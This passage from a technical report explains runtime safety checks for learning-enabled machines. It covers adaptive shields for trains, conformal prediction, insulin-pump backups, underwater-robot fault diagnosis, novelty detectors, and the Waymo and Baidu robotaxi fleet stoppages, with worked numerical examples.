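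### Proofs for a family of models

In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the check itself adaptive. Before deployment, engineers prove that the check, called a shield, is safe for every model in a family. During operation, the software uses measurements to rule out some of those models.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The driver or software commands an acceleration u, but the train's true acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. At full braking the command is u = −B. If θ is at least θ₁ and φ is at most φ₁, the train slows at a rate of at least θ₁B − φ₁. The engineers prove that a train at position x with speed v is safe as long as

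x + v²/(2(θ₁B − φ₁)) ≤ e

whatever θ₁ and φ₁ turn out to be, provided that they are correct bounds and the guaranteed braking rate is positive.

Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the train is travelling at 20 m/s. With cautious starting values of θ₁ = 0.6 and φ₁ = 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 m/s², and the train must begin braking 400 metres before e. If measurements support θ₁ = 0.9 and φ₁ = 0.05, it can wait until about 235 metres before e. The proof already covers both pairs of values, so nobody has to repeat it.

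The measurements are noisy, so the bounds can only be probably correct. Suppose each reading of φ has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the software wants a bound with a one-in-10⁸ chance of being wrong. It must add a margin of 0.56 m/s² if it uses a single reading, but only 0.11 m/s² if it averages 25 independent readings. Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineers will accept. A budget of 10⁻⁶ allows 100 such bounds. When the budget runs out, the software stops narrowing the family and keeps the bounds it has.

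A learning algorithm can decide when to use the budget and which readings to combine, but it must do so without seeing the readings' values. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep the most favourable, which would make the stated probability false. The shield also prevents the software from reusing a reading in later control steps.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations of trains, a robot that had to find a bridge across a river in the dark, and an aircraft avoiding another aircraft. The table compares controllers that learned with no shield, with an adaptive shield, and with a shield whose bounds never narrowed. Higher scores are better.

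| Task | Score, no shield | Score, adaptive shield | Score, fixed bounds | Crashes in training, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train shuttling over a hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on unfamiliar, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, with noisier sensors | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

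Neither the fixed nor the adaptive shield allowed a crash during or after training. The adaptive shield's scoring advantage over the fixed one was largest in the robot task. With fixed bounds, the robot could never rule out that the river lay in front of it. With an adaptive shield, it learned to approach the bank, switch on its lamp and follow the river until it found the bridge. In the aircraft task, the software tried to determine whether the other pilot was following the standard avoidance rules and, if so, made a gentler manoeuvre.

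These results confirm that the proven guarantee holds for the software in simulations that match the proof's assumptions. The guarantee requires correct models of both the machine and the sensor noise. Suppose the acceleration sensor in the example also has a constant error of 0.2 m/s² in the dangerous direction. The wide margin from one reading would normally cover this error, but the margin of 0.11 from 25 readings would not, and the new bound would almost certainly be wrong. Averaging reduces random noise but not constant error, so in this case the shield becomes less safe as it takes more readings.

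A change in the train is also a problem. Engineers can state how quickly quantities such as the track's slope may change along the route, and the software loosens old bounds on them as the train moves. But it treats quantities such as θ as constant and never loosens their bounds. If rain weakened the brakes after the software had narrowed the bounds on θ, the shield would still rely on the braking measured in dry weather.

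### A model that changes at every step

Sah, Singh and Keshavan (2026), in *ASACK*, allow for continual change. Their robots plan with a learned model of their own dynamics, and the software corrects that model at every control step. A neural network, trained beforehand and then fixed, converts the robot's state into a longer list of numbers z that evolves almost linearly:

z′ = Az + Bu

where u is the command and z′ is the value of z one step later. Only the matrices A and B change in operation. Each update compares the model's recent predictions with what happened and moves A and B to reduce the difference.

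Because the update is linear, Sah and colleagues can bound the error in the two matrices. If the starting error is E and the true dynamics change by at most ν per step, then after k steps the error is at most

ρᵏE + ν(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ)

ρ measures how much of the error remains after each update. If ρ is 0.9, the long-run error is at most 10ν, and if ρ is 0.99, it is at most 100ν. As with the adaptive flight controllers, learning depends on varied movement, and here more varied movement lowers ρ. The planner therefore favors movements that would provide more information about the dynamics, as long as they satisfy the safety constraints.

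The main constraint uses a function h(x) that is positive when the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. For the predicted next state x′, the planner requires

h(x′) ≥ (1 − c)h(x) + Lδ

where c limits how fast the robot may approach the edge, L is how steeply h can change, and δ is a margin for errors in the prediction. If h is the distance to an obstacle's safety zone, L is 1. With c = 0.2, δ = 0.05 metres and a robot 0.5 metres from the zone, the next predicted position must be at least 0.45 metres away. The true position is then at least 0.4 metres away, provided that the prediction is off by no more than 0.05.

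Sah and colleagues prove that this keeps the robot safe indefinitely if δ comes from the error bound above. In practice, when ρ was close to 1, that δ was so large that the planner could find no permitted movement in tight spaces. The software therefore takes δ from recent prediction errors, such as a value that 99.9 percent of them did not exceed. This technique, conformal prediction, gives a weaker guarantee. If each step has at most a 0.001 chance of being unsafe, the chance that all T steps are safe is at least 1 − 0.001T. At ten steps a second, that lower limit reaches zero after 100 seconds.

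The weaker guarantee also assumes that the recent errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when a robot has just stepped onto ice, because its next error is likely to be larger than all the recent ones. The planner may also break the constraint, with a penalty, when it would otherwise find no route through a narrow gap, and the guarantee does not hold for that step. A separate constraint still prevents it from planning a position inside a fixed obstacle.

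Sah and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, a simulated quadrotor in wind, a more detailed simulation of a commercial arm, and a real TurtleBot3 (a small wheeled robot). They report no safety violations in the constrained environments and lower tracking errors than a method that retrains a neural network during operation. The experiments support the practical method, but the stronger of the two proofs applies to a margin that the robots did not use.

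### Recalibrating uncertainty

A system can respond to changing conditions while adapting far less than this. For example, the calibration step from the first section widens the predicted regions for other cars when those cars slide on snow. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which updates such regions without assuming anything about how conditions change.

Let α be the share of predictions that engineers will allow to miss, such as 1 percent. The software keeps a working rate αₜ and makes the region just large enough to have covered a share 1 − αₜ of past errors. After each prediction it applies

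αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ)

where γ is the step size and mₜ is 1 if the car was outside the region and 0 if it was inside. A miss lowers the working rate and so enlarges the next region. A hit raises the rate slightly and shrinks the region.

Adding up T of these updates gives the average miss rate exactly. If the working rate starts at α₁ and ends at α′, the average is

α + (α₁ − α′)/(γT)

The working rate stays bounded. If it falls below zero, the prediction region covers every possible outcome, so the next prediction cannot miss and the rate rises. If it exceeds one, the region is empty, so the next prediction must miss and the rate falls. The second term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the average miss rate approaches α on any road and in any weather.

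That average can hide a dangerous few seconds. Suppose α and γ are both 0.01 and the software makes ten predictions a second. The vehicle drives for three minutes on an easy road without a miss, and the working rate climbs from 0.01 to 0.19. The regions are now so small that they would have covered only 81 percent of past errors. Then the road turns to snow, and other cars slide so far that every one leaves its region. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0099, so it takes 20 misses, or two seconds, before the region becomes unlimited. At 50 km/h the vehicle covers 28 metres in that time. The miss rate for the whole drive is still 20 in 1,820, or 1.1 percent, close to the 1 percent target.

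Recalibrated regions can meet their long-run coverage target and still be useless. Software that predicted a region covering every possible position 99 times and an empty region once would also miss only 1 percent of the time. If a decision module uses recalibrated regions to judge whether the vehicle can still stop, engineers need a separate argument for the moments just after a change. Sah and colleagues' margin has a probability guarantee for each step, but it loses that guarantee at the same moments, when the errors stop being exchangeable.

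### Adaptive insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, in amounts that vary from person to person. An automated system measures glucose with a sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. Adapting the dose to the patient is useful, but too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can be life-threatening.

Simplex is harder to apply to an insulin pump than to a rover because the pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered. After an excessive dose, a backup can at most stop delivering more. Whether a state is recoverable depends on both the current glucose level and the insulin already in the body. Suppose a patient's glucose is 7 mmol/L, the lower safe limit is 4, and the insulin already delivered will lower it by another 2. If the pump stops now, glucose will fall to 5. A further dose that would lower it by 1.5 is unrecoverable,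 even though the current reading is well inside the safe range, because glucose would then fall to 3.5 even if the pump stopped immediately afterward.

Phan and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a simulated patient. They deliberately undertrained the dosing network to imitate a controller whose assumptions did not fit the patient. The decision module simulated each proposed dose and stopped the pump if glucose could otherwise fall below 4 mmol/L. Takeover and retraining occurred in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none.

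The improvement is large, but retraining, the decision module and the test all used the same linear equations to represent the patient. The method also assumes that the software knows the patient's full state. A glucose sensor does not measure how much insulin has yet to act, so a real device would have to estimate it from past doses and readings. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are prone to error.

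A small error of this kind can make the backup fail. Suppose the software predicts that the insulin already delivered will lower the patient's glucose from 7 to 4.5 mmol/L, but exercise has made the patient 50 percent more sensitive to it. Glucose will fall to 3.25 mmol/L even if the pump stops immediately. Engineers could cap the total dose over several hours at an amount safe for a more sensitive patient, but people who need more insulin would then spend longer with high glucose.

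High glucose is dangerous too, and stopping the pump makes it worse. Phan and colleagues gave the safe range as 4 to 11 mmol/L, but their recoverable set protects only the lower limit. The network's reward discouraged high glucose but did not guarantee against it. A stopped rover is safe as long as the obstacles stay still, but a patient with a stopped pump needs insulin again within hours. A safety case would therefore need a second backup, such as an alarm that prompts the patient to take insulin by other means.

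### When the check is wrong

All these guarantees hold only while the check uses an accurate model of the machine and its surroundings. In the running example, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead, and the decision module uses the friction value for dry asphalt. It calculates a stopping distance of 12 metres and classifies the state as recoverable. On packed snow the vehicle needs 49 metres, so it has already left the true recoverable set. If it braked fully now, it would hit the obstacle at about 31 km/h. But the module will not trigger full braking until the obstacle is about 12 metres away, so the vehicle will hit it at about 43 km/h.

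Retraining can make such an error harder to notice. In Neural Simplex, the penalties come from a simulation of the machine. If the simulation assumes too much grip, the network learns to satisfy the mistaken check, and takeovers become rarer. Engineers could not tell from the takeover rate alone whether the vehicle had become safer or the network had learned to satisfy a mistaken check.

Errors in sensing have the same effect. The rover's proof assumes that no obstacle protrudes more than a centimetre into the blind spot between two neighbouring sensors, but a thin pole might violate that assumption. In the Phoenix collisions, a decision module that used the same mistaken prediction of the pickup's motion would have approved the same path, and even a fully verified braking controller would have received the order to brake too late. A separate sensor or a simpler method of detecting obstacles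 would help if it did not fail in the same situations.

Engineers can also make the check's assumptions more cautious, but always assuming packed snow would keep the vehicle needlessly slow on dry roads. With adaptive shielding, the vehicle could start with the cautious value and relax it as it measured better grip. But the wheels can only measure grip on the road beneath them, and the vehicle may have to stop on snow that begins within the next 12 metres. A camera can cover that distance, but the proof would then depend on a learned component's estimate of friction.

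## On-board fault detection and fallback with a fixed model

A fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can look for its weak points before release and prepare a response to each one they find. In operation, the software has to detect that something is wrong, identify the problem, and select the right response.

### A weak thruster on an underwater robot

Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, simulated an underwater robot that follows a pipe. When one of its thrusters loses power, the robot deals with the fault in five steps:

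1. A small neural network reads 13 input values and chooses one of 22 states, such as one particular thruster working at about two thirds of its normal efficiency.
2. A monitor decides whether to trust this diagnosis.
3. If the monitor accepts it, the software chooses a response according to which thruster is weak and how badly.
4. The robot continues its mission with less thrust.
5. If a more serious problem develops, separate rules end the mission. A low battery or a failed sensor, for example, makes the robot surface.

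In the second step, the monitor compares the new reading with stored examples of each state. Suppose the network diagnoses a weak thruster, but only 3 of 1,000 stored examples of that fault were as unusual as the new reading. The diagnosis then has a credibility of about 0.003. The monitor also checks whether any other state fits the reading well.

In the third step, the software adjusts the thrusters to compensate for the fault. If the left and right thrusters each push with 10 newtons and the right one drops to 6, the imbalance turns the robot to the right. The software then lowers the left thruster to 6 newtons, so the robot goes straight again with 60 percent of its original thrust. For a severe fault, the software turns both thrusters off and uses the others.

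The monitor raised the accuracy of the network's diagnoses from 84 to 94 percent by rejecting 12.5 percent of them. The network's own probabilities were much less useful for deciding which diagnoses to accept, since requiring a probability of at least 0.99 meant rejecting 81 percent of them.

Stojcsics and colleagues then tested 20 faults, with each of four thrusters at five levels of efficiency. Without a response, the robot has no recorded completion time for eight of them, presumably because it never finished. Reallocating the thrust reduced these eight to two. The average distance from the planned path fell from 5.75 to 1.99 metres, compared with 1.63 metres for a healthy robot. (The paper's summary gives 1.69 metres instead of 1.99, which is lower than its detailed results imply.) The software took 1.4 to 8.4 seconds to reallocate thrust, and the longest delay was for a mild fault.

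In the two remaining failures, a thruster was working at 41 percent efficiency. The network had identified the right thruster both times, but the response was inadequate.

The design's default is also questionable, because the software treats the robot as healthy when the monitor rejects a diagnosis. This prevents the software from turning off a good thruster by mistake, but a fault unlike any of the stored examples gets no response at this stage.

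### Component faults, unfamiliar inputs and departures from the ODD

A learned system can fail even without a component fault such as a broken thruster, either because an input is unlike its training data or because the system has left its operational design domain (ODD). Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, recommend separate monitors for the ODD and for unfamiliar inputs, and add a third type that looks for abnormal behaviour in the model's outputs or internal signals.

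A NASA project shows how these problems differ in practice. He and Schumann (2024), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers. A conventional program monitors the system using rules such as these:

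| Problem | Example | What the monitor checks | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | Dirt on the camera lens | Which part of the image is blocked | Switch to a network less sensitive to dirt |
| Input unlike the training data | Aircraft enters halfway along the runway | Whether the training runs covered this position | Use another network or the fallback |
| Departure from the ODD | Taxiing in the late afternoon | Local time | Do not use the network |

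The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m. It worked well around noon, but its performance dropped after 2 p.m., and by mid-afternoon the aircraft's own shadow on the runway made the system effectively useless. He and Schumann therefore restricted the system to between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. to limit its exposure to unfamiliar images. A clock is far more reliable than a learned shadow detector, but the time of day only roughly indicates whether shadows will be a problem. The rule would ground the aircraft on a cloudy afternoon with no shadows, and it allows half an hour of operation after performance begins to fall.

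Many ODD limits cannot be measured so simply. To train a detector that recognises the edge of the ODD, the National Academies committee recommends that engineers "surround" the domain with examples of every way a system could leave it. They then have to choose a threshold that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms.

### How novelty detectors work

Dietterich describes two common ways to detect novelty. A distance-based detector measures how far a new input is from the most similar training example and raises an alarm if the distance is large. A density-based detector estimates a probability density P(x) from the training data and raises an alarm if −ln P(x) is high, which means that inputs like the new one were rare in training.

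Suppose a detector measures only the length of other vehicles. The vehicles in its training data average 4.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the longest is 5.8 metres. A 7-metre vehicle is 1.2 metres from the nearest example. It is also five standard deviations above the average, so under a normal distribution its −ln P(x) is 12.5 higher than that of an average vehicle. A detector using either measure would probably flag it. But a 4.6-metre pickup being towed backwards would look ordinary, because its length is normal and the detector ignores which way it is facing.

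Deep networks have the same weakness, except that engineers do not choose what the network measures. Comparing images pixel by pixel is not useful, so detectors usually compare features that a network has learned. A network trained to classify images learns only the features it needs to tell its known classes apart. If a new object differs in some other way, those features may not reflect the difference.

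Dietterich and Guyer tested this in 2022 with CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained a network on six of the classes, then gave it images from all ten. The network converted each image into 384 numbers, the coordinates of a point in an abstract space. Training had pulled the six known classes outwards from the centre of this space into separate clusters. Most images from the four novel classes stayed near the centre, and others landed among the known clusters.

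A detector that flags only points far from the centre would therefore miss most of the novel images. A detector that measures familiarity, meaning how strongly an image shows the features of any known class, can detect the novel images near the centre because they show few of these features. But no detector that relies on the same 384 numbers can reliably identify the novel images inside the known clusters, because the network has already lost the information that distinguished them from the known classes.

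Training a network on a much wider range of images should help it represent unfamiliar objects. Dietterich's example is a OneWheel, a one-wheeled electric board, which a broadly trained network might represent well without having seen one. He also says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. Engineers can test a detector on unusual objects left out of its training data, but the National Academies committee points out that they cannot check before deployment whether those objects are representative of the unexpected ones the detector will encounter.

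### False alarms when novelty is rare

Researchers typically test these detectors on equal numbers of familiar and novel examples, according to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Almost everything on the road is familiar, so a much larger share of alarms will be false there than in those tests.

Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of novel objects and wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar ones. In a balanced test, 99 percent of its alarms are correct. Now suppose that only one object in 10,000 on the road is novel. Among a million objects:

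- 100 are novel, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 999,900 are familiar, and the detector flags 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, are correct. In general, if π is the share of objects that are novel, s the share of novel objects that the detector catches, and f the share of familiar objects that it wrongly flags, the probability that an alarm is correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

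At a false alarm rate f of 1 percent, a vehicle that passes 1,000 objects an hour would have a false alarm every six minutes and meet a novel object about once in ten hours. For half the alarms to be correct, f would have to fall to about 0.01 percent.

Engineers can remove brief false alarms by requiring a problem to persist before the system responds. In a 2023 version of He and Schumann's study, one rule switches networks only after the camera image has been poor for at least 10 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for an aircraft taxiing slowly, but a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in 10 seconds. Requiring persistence also cannot remove a false alarm that recurs in every image of the same object.

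### Hedging and redundancy

An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being correct is still useful if the response does little harm. Suppose that slowing down does 1 unit of harm, on an arbitrary scale, and prevents an average of 500 units when an object really is novel. Slowing for every object would prevent an average of only 0.05 units each time, which is less than the harm it does. Slowing after an alarm prevents about 4.9 units. Emergency braking might prevent no more harm than slowing down but do 20 units of harm because of the risk that another vehicle hits the car from behind. The vehicle should therefore slow down for the alarm but not brake hard.

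Slowing down also gives the vehicle more time to observe an object before reaching it. If its software usually recognises objects within 40 metres, a car travelling at 50 km/h has 2.9 seconds between recognising an object and reaching it. At 30 km/h it has 4.8 seconds. Slowing down matters even more on the packed snow of the running example, where the car needs 49 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 18 from 30 km/h. If it slows early, it can wait until it recognises the object and still have room to stop. The National Academies committee suggests that it could also turn up its headlights at night.

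A better look does not help if the model makes the same error at every distance, as Waymo's software did with the towed pickup in Phoenix. A different kind of sensor may provide an independent check. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 percent of obstacles, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy spray, that cause alone makes both sensors miss one obstacle in 1,000, ten times as many as if their misses were independent.

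Engineers also have to decide what to do when redundant sensors disagree. If either sensor can trigger a response, the system misses fewer obstacles but responds to the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the system then ignores every obstacle that either sensor misses. The system can avoid part of this trade-off by responding mildly when one sensor raises an alarm and more strongly when both do.

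### Switching between prepared networks

The NASA aircraft has two trained networks. The first performs better overall, but its estimates fail when dirt covers certain parts of the lens. The second is less accurate on a clean lens but less sensitive to dirt. In simulation, He and Schumann mapped these critical areas so that the monitor can switch steering to the second network when dirt appears in one of them. Both networks' weights stay fixed.

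If neither network meets the requirements, the monitor switches to a conventional fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) lists several fallbacks, from dead reckoning to stopping the aircraft and calling a remote operator. Dead reckoning estimates the aircraft's position from its speed and direction, so errors build up and it works only for a short time. At 5 metres per second, for example, a 2-degree error in direction puts the estimated position off by about 5 metres after 30 seconds.

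The monitor also needs rules for how it switches. One rule limits how often it can switch back and forth, and a gradual handover can prevent a sudden steering movement. Other rules detect trouble that develops over time. For example, one raises an alarm if the aircraft points more than 10 degrees away from the runway's direction for about 10 seconds. At the same assumed speed of 5 metres per second, the aircraft could move almost 9 metres sideways before the alarm.

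The simulations helped engineers decide where the system should operate. When He and colleagues varied the starting position and direction, only about half the runs stayed within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centre line. Runs that started to the left of the line succeeded much more often than those that started to the right. The monitor can therefore prevent the system from starting where the simulations predict failure.

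These results show where the networks work and fail, but neither study counts how many failures the monitor prevented. The monitor also gets its estimates of position and direction from the network it is monitoring. If the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is close to the centre line, a rule that checks the estimated distance will not detect the error. He and Schumann partly address this with separate signals, including satellite navigation, and with a rule that flags outputs that stay constant for too long.

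### When a whole fleet uses the same fallback

Stopping and asking a person for help is a reasonable fallback for one vehicle, but it assumes that someone can answer quickly and that a stopped vehicle does little harm. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 undermined both assumptions.

A fire at a substation left nearly a third of the city without power, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted a few days later, that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But sometimes a vehicle asked a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed, and waited for an answer.

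Waymo gave a fuller account in a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. According to Waymo (2026), 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some time between noon and 11 p.m. They had few problems at first. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some vehicles remained stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

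This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can answer 20 requests a minute. Vehicles rarely wait long when 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five vehicles a minute. After half an hour, 150 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. The waiting vehicles also block traffic, which may delay other vehicles and generate more requests. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each vehicle separately.

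Under the CPUC's definition, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other vehicles. Waymo cautioned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it is not a count of vehicles stuck at dark traffic lights.

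Accounts of the effect on emergency services differ. Waymo's filing mentions two vehicles that first responders had to move. But at a city hearing in March 2026, the head of San Francisco's emergency department said that city responders had moved many stalled vehicles. According to The Voice of San Francisco, she also described 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, including one that kept a member of her staff on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that video shown at the hearing included fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo vehicles.

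Waymo made two technical changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Previously, each vehicle had detected its own uncertainty, but staff had no automatic warning that hundreds were sending the same request. Waymo can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that vehicles there request confirmation less often. This relaxes a check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. Waymo has not published how often its vehicles make mistakes at dark intersections when they proceed without confirmation, so outsiders cannot judge how much risk this adds.

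More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police attributed this to a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their vehicle had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

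*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, says that the vehicles stopped as a precaution after losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and that several other drivers then crashed into stationary robotaxis. That explanation is unofficial, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu still had not disclosed the cause by early September. If the column is right, the vehicles' driving systems may have been working normally when the fallback put their passengers in danger.

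The column also describes a draft Chinese standard that would require automated vehicles to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance using their own systems. That would remove their shared dependency on remote help in these situations, but they could still all respond in the same way at once. If every vehicle stops in its lane when it loses its connection, a network failure will still block the city. Pulling over or leaving the main road before stopping would be safer, if the vehicles can find enough space. Engineers therefore have to test a fallback both with one vehicle and with hundreds using it at once.

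### Faults that nobody foresaw

On-board software can sometimes respond safely to a fault without knowing its cause. Suppose a fishing net catches the underwater robot and drags it sideways. None of the 22 states in the robot's diagnostic network represents a net, so the monitor may accept a wrong diagnosis and make the software reduce thrust when the robot needs more, or reject the diagnosis and leave the robot in its normal mode. But if the robot loses sight of the pipe for 120 seconds, a separate rule makes it stop following its route and wait. Other rules send it home if it goes too far away and make it surface if its battery runs low.

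These rules detect a fault by its effects, which are easier to list in advance than its causes. A vehicle may leave its path because of a net, a broken thruster or a software error, and one rule can detect all three. This is the main way on-board mitigation can deal with a fault nobody foresaw. It works only if the fault has an effect that the system measures, the system detects it in time, and the prepared response is still safe. Surfacing meets the last condition for most faults, but not if a net is holding the vehicle down.

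A monitor that checked for blocked cameras, unusual shapes or missing data might not have detected the fault behind the Phoenix collisions, because the error was in the prediction. A rule based on effects, such as braking whenever the measured gap to any object closes too quickly, could have slowed the impacts, though perhaps not prevented them.

On-board mitigation also does not change the fixed model. If a vehicle's detector misses an unfamiliar object once, it will probably do so again under similar conditions. The rest of the fleet has the same weakness until engineers find the cause and change the software.

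## From field event to approved software update

Lifecycle engineering removes such a weakness by using what happened to one vehicle to update the software of the whole fleet. Developers divide the work in different ways, but a complete loop has about ten steps. The last step, monitoring, supplies the events that start the next round.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
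| Recording | Sensor data and the software's internal signals | A saved clip of an unusual event | Nothing triggers the recording |
| Triage | Thousands of clips | A short list, ranked by severity and frequency | A reviewer dismisses a serious event as a one-off |
| Finding the cause | The clip and the exact software version | An explanation that engineers can reproduce | Engineers find one cause when there are several |
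| Scenario catalogue | The explained event | A scenario with adjustable speeds, distances and so on | The scenario fits only the original event |
| Data collection | The scenario | Recorded or simulated examples with correct answers | The simulation differs from the road |
| Retraining | Old and new examples | A candidate version | The candidate loses an old skill |
| Regression tests | The candidate and the whole catalogue | A list of what improved and what got worse | The catalogue lacks the case that got worse |
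| Trial without control authority | The candidate, running beside the current version | A record of where the two disagree | Traffic never reacts to the candidate's choices |
| Staged release | The approved candidate | A growing share of the fleet on the new version | A rare fault appears only once every vehicle has it |
| Monitoring | Field data from the new version | Evidence that the problem has gone, or a new event | The measurements miss the failures that matter |

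### Near misses

A vehicle's sensors produce far more data than it can store or send, so the software keeps only the moments that a trigger selects. Collisions are an obvious trigger, but they are rare. Dietterich treats near misses as evidence of new kinds of failure before those failures hurt anyone. During design, engineers define hazardous states and put safety margins around them. The vehicle can then record each time it enters a margin, such as when it passes too close to an object or brakes hard.

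Near misses can reveal a harmful update much sooner than deaths can. The earlier fleet of 10,000 vehicles drives 2.5 million hours a month. At 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, it would have one death in about 40 months. At one near miss per 10,000 hours, it would record about 58 near misses a week. An update that doubled the near-miss rate would produce about 117 in its first week, far outside the normal variation.

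Near misses and deaths do not always rise and fall together. An update might reduce hard braking behind other cars but make the vehicle worse at detecting cyclists in the dark. The vehicle does not brake hard for a cyclist it never detects, so the near-miss count could fall while the danger grew.

Other people's reactions can also hide the vehicle's mistakes. In Dietterich's example, a car has to stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car measures a gap that meets the requirement and records no problem. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss, because the car would have violated the requirement if the pedestrian had not jumped.

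He proposes to detect such events using Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Suppose the car passes 2.5 metres from a pedestrian who has just jumped back 1.5 metres. The software would infer from the recording how she was moving beforehand, remove the jump, keep everything else the same, and recalculate the gap. The gap would have been 1 metre, so the car should save the clip.

Deciding which movements to remove is difficult. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb for a car to pass is also avoiding a collision, and if the software removed that decision too, it would report a near miss at almost every crossing. Dietterich offers the idea as a thesis topic, so its false alarm rate is still unknown.

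### Safety performance indicators

A count of near misses is more useful if it can show that part of the safety case is wrong. The National Academies explain that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for each claim in a safety case. In UL 4600, a safety performance indicator tests one of these claims by comparing a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to correct the vehicle or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

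Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a vehicle fails to stay stopped for a loading school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet meets 5,000 such buses a week, it should have no more than about four failures in eight weeks. If the claim were true, the chance of twelve or more failures would be below one in 1,000, so that many would be strong evidence against it.

This calculation needs the number of encounters, the number of failures, and a reliable way to detect failures. If the software doesn't recognise that a bus has its stop signals on, it will log an ordinary pass, and the error will make the indicator look better instead of worse. An independent source, such as a camera on the bus, avoids that problem.

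### From one event to a set of scenarios

Once a reviewer has selected an event, engineers have to reproduce it, which can take a lot of information. For example, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Waymo's school-bus violations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the software version, the vehicle's planned path, the predicted paths of other road users, and details of any remote assistance for each incident. It also asked how Waymo had first learned of the incident and how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

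Dietterich would like software to help with the diagnosis. The software would need a causal model of the whole system, including how information flows between components, to suggest which ones contributed to the problem. The repair might range from retraining one component to redesigning the system.

Engineers then turn the event into a scenario with features they can vary. For the towed pickup in Phoenix, these might include its angle to the tow truck, its speed, its distance, the light and the number of lanes it blocks. Ten values for each feature would give 100,000 combinations, too many to stage on a test track, so engineers have to choose which ones to record or simulate.

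One of Dietterich's proposals is to look for inputs between two known examples where the network behaves strangely. Suppose the right speed is 20 km/h with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 40 km/h with the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. A straight line between the two gives 30 km/h at 15 metres. If the network outputs 45 km/h, engineers would generate that scene, determine the correct speed and add both to the training data. The straight line is only a guide to where to look, because the correct response may itself change abruptly.

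### AdvSim

AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues, searches for dangerous scenes directly. As Dietterich describes it, the software starts with a recording of an expert's drive, including the lidar data, a map and the paths of other road users. It then works as follows:

1. It changes the acceleration and turning of one or more nearby vehicles.
2. It simulates the lidar data that the altered traffic would produce.
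3. It runs the complete driving system on those data and scores the result for collisions, traffic violations and passenger discomfort.
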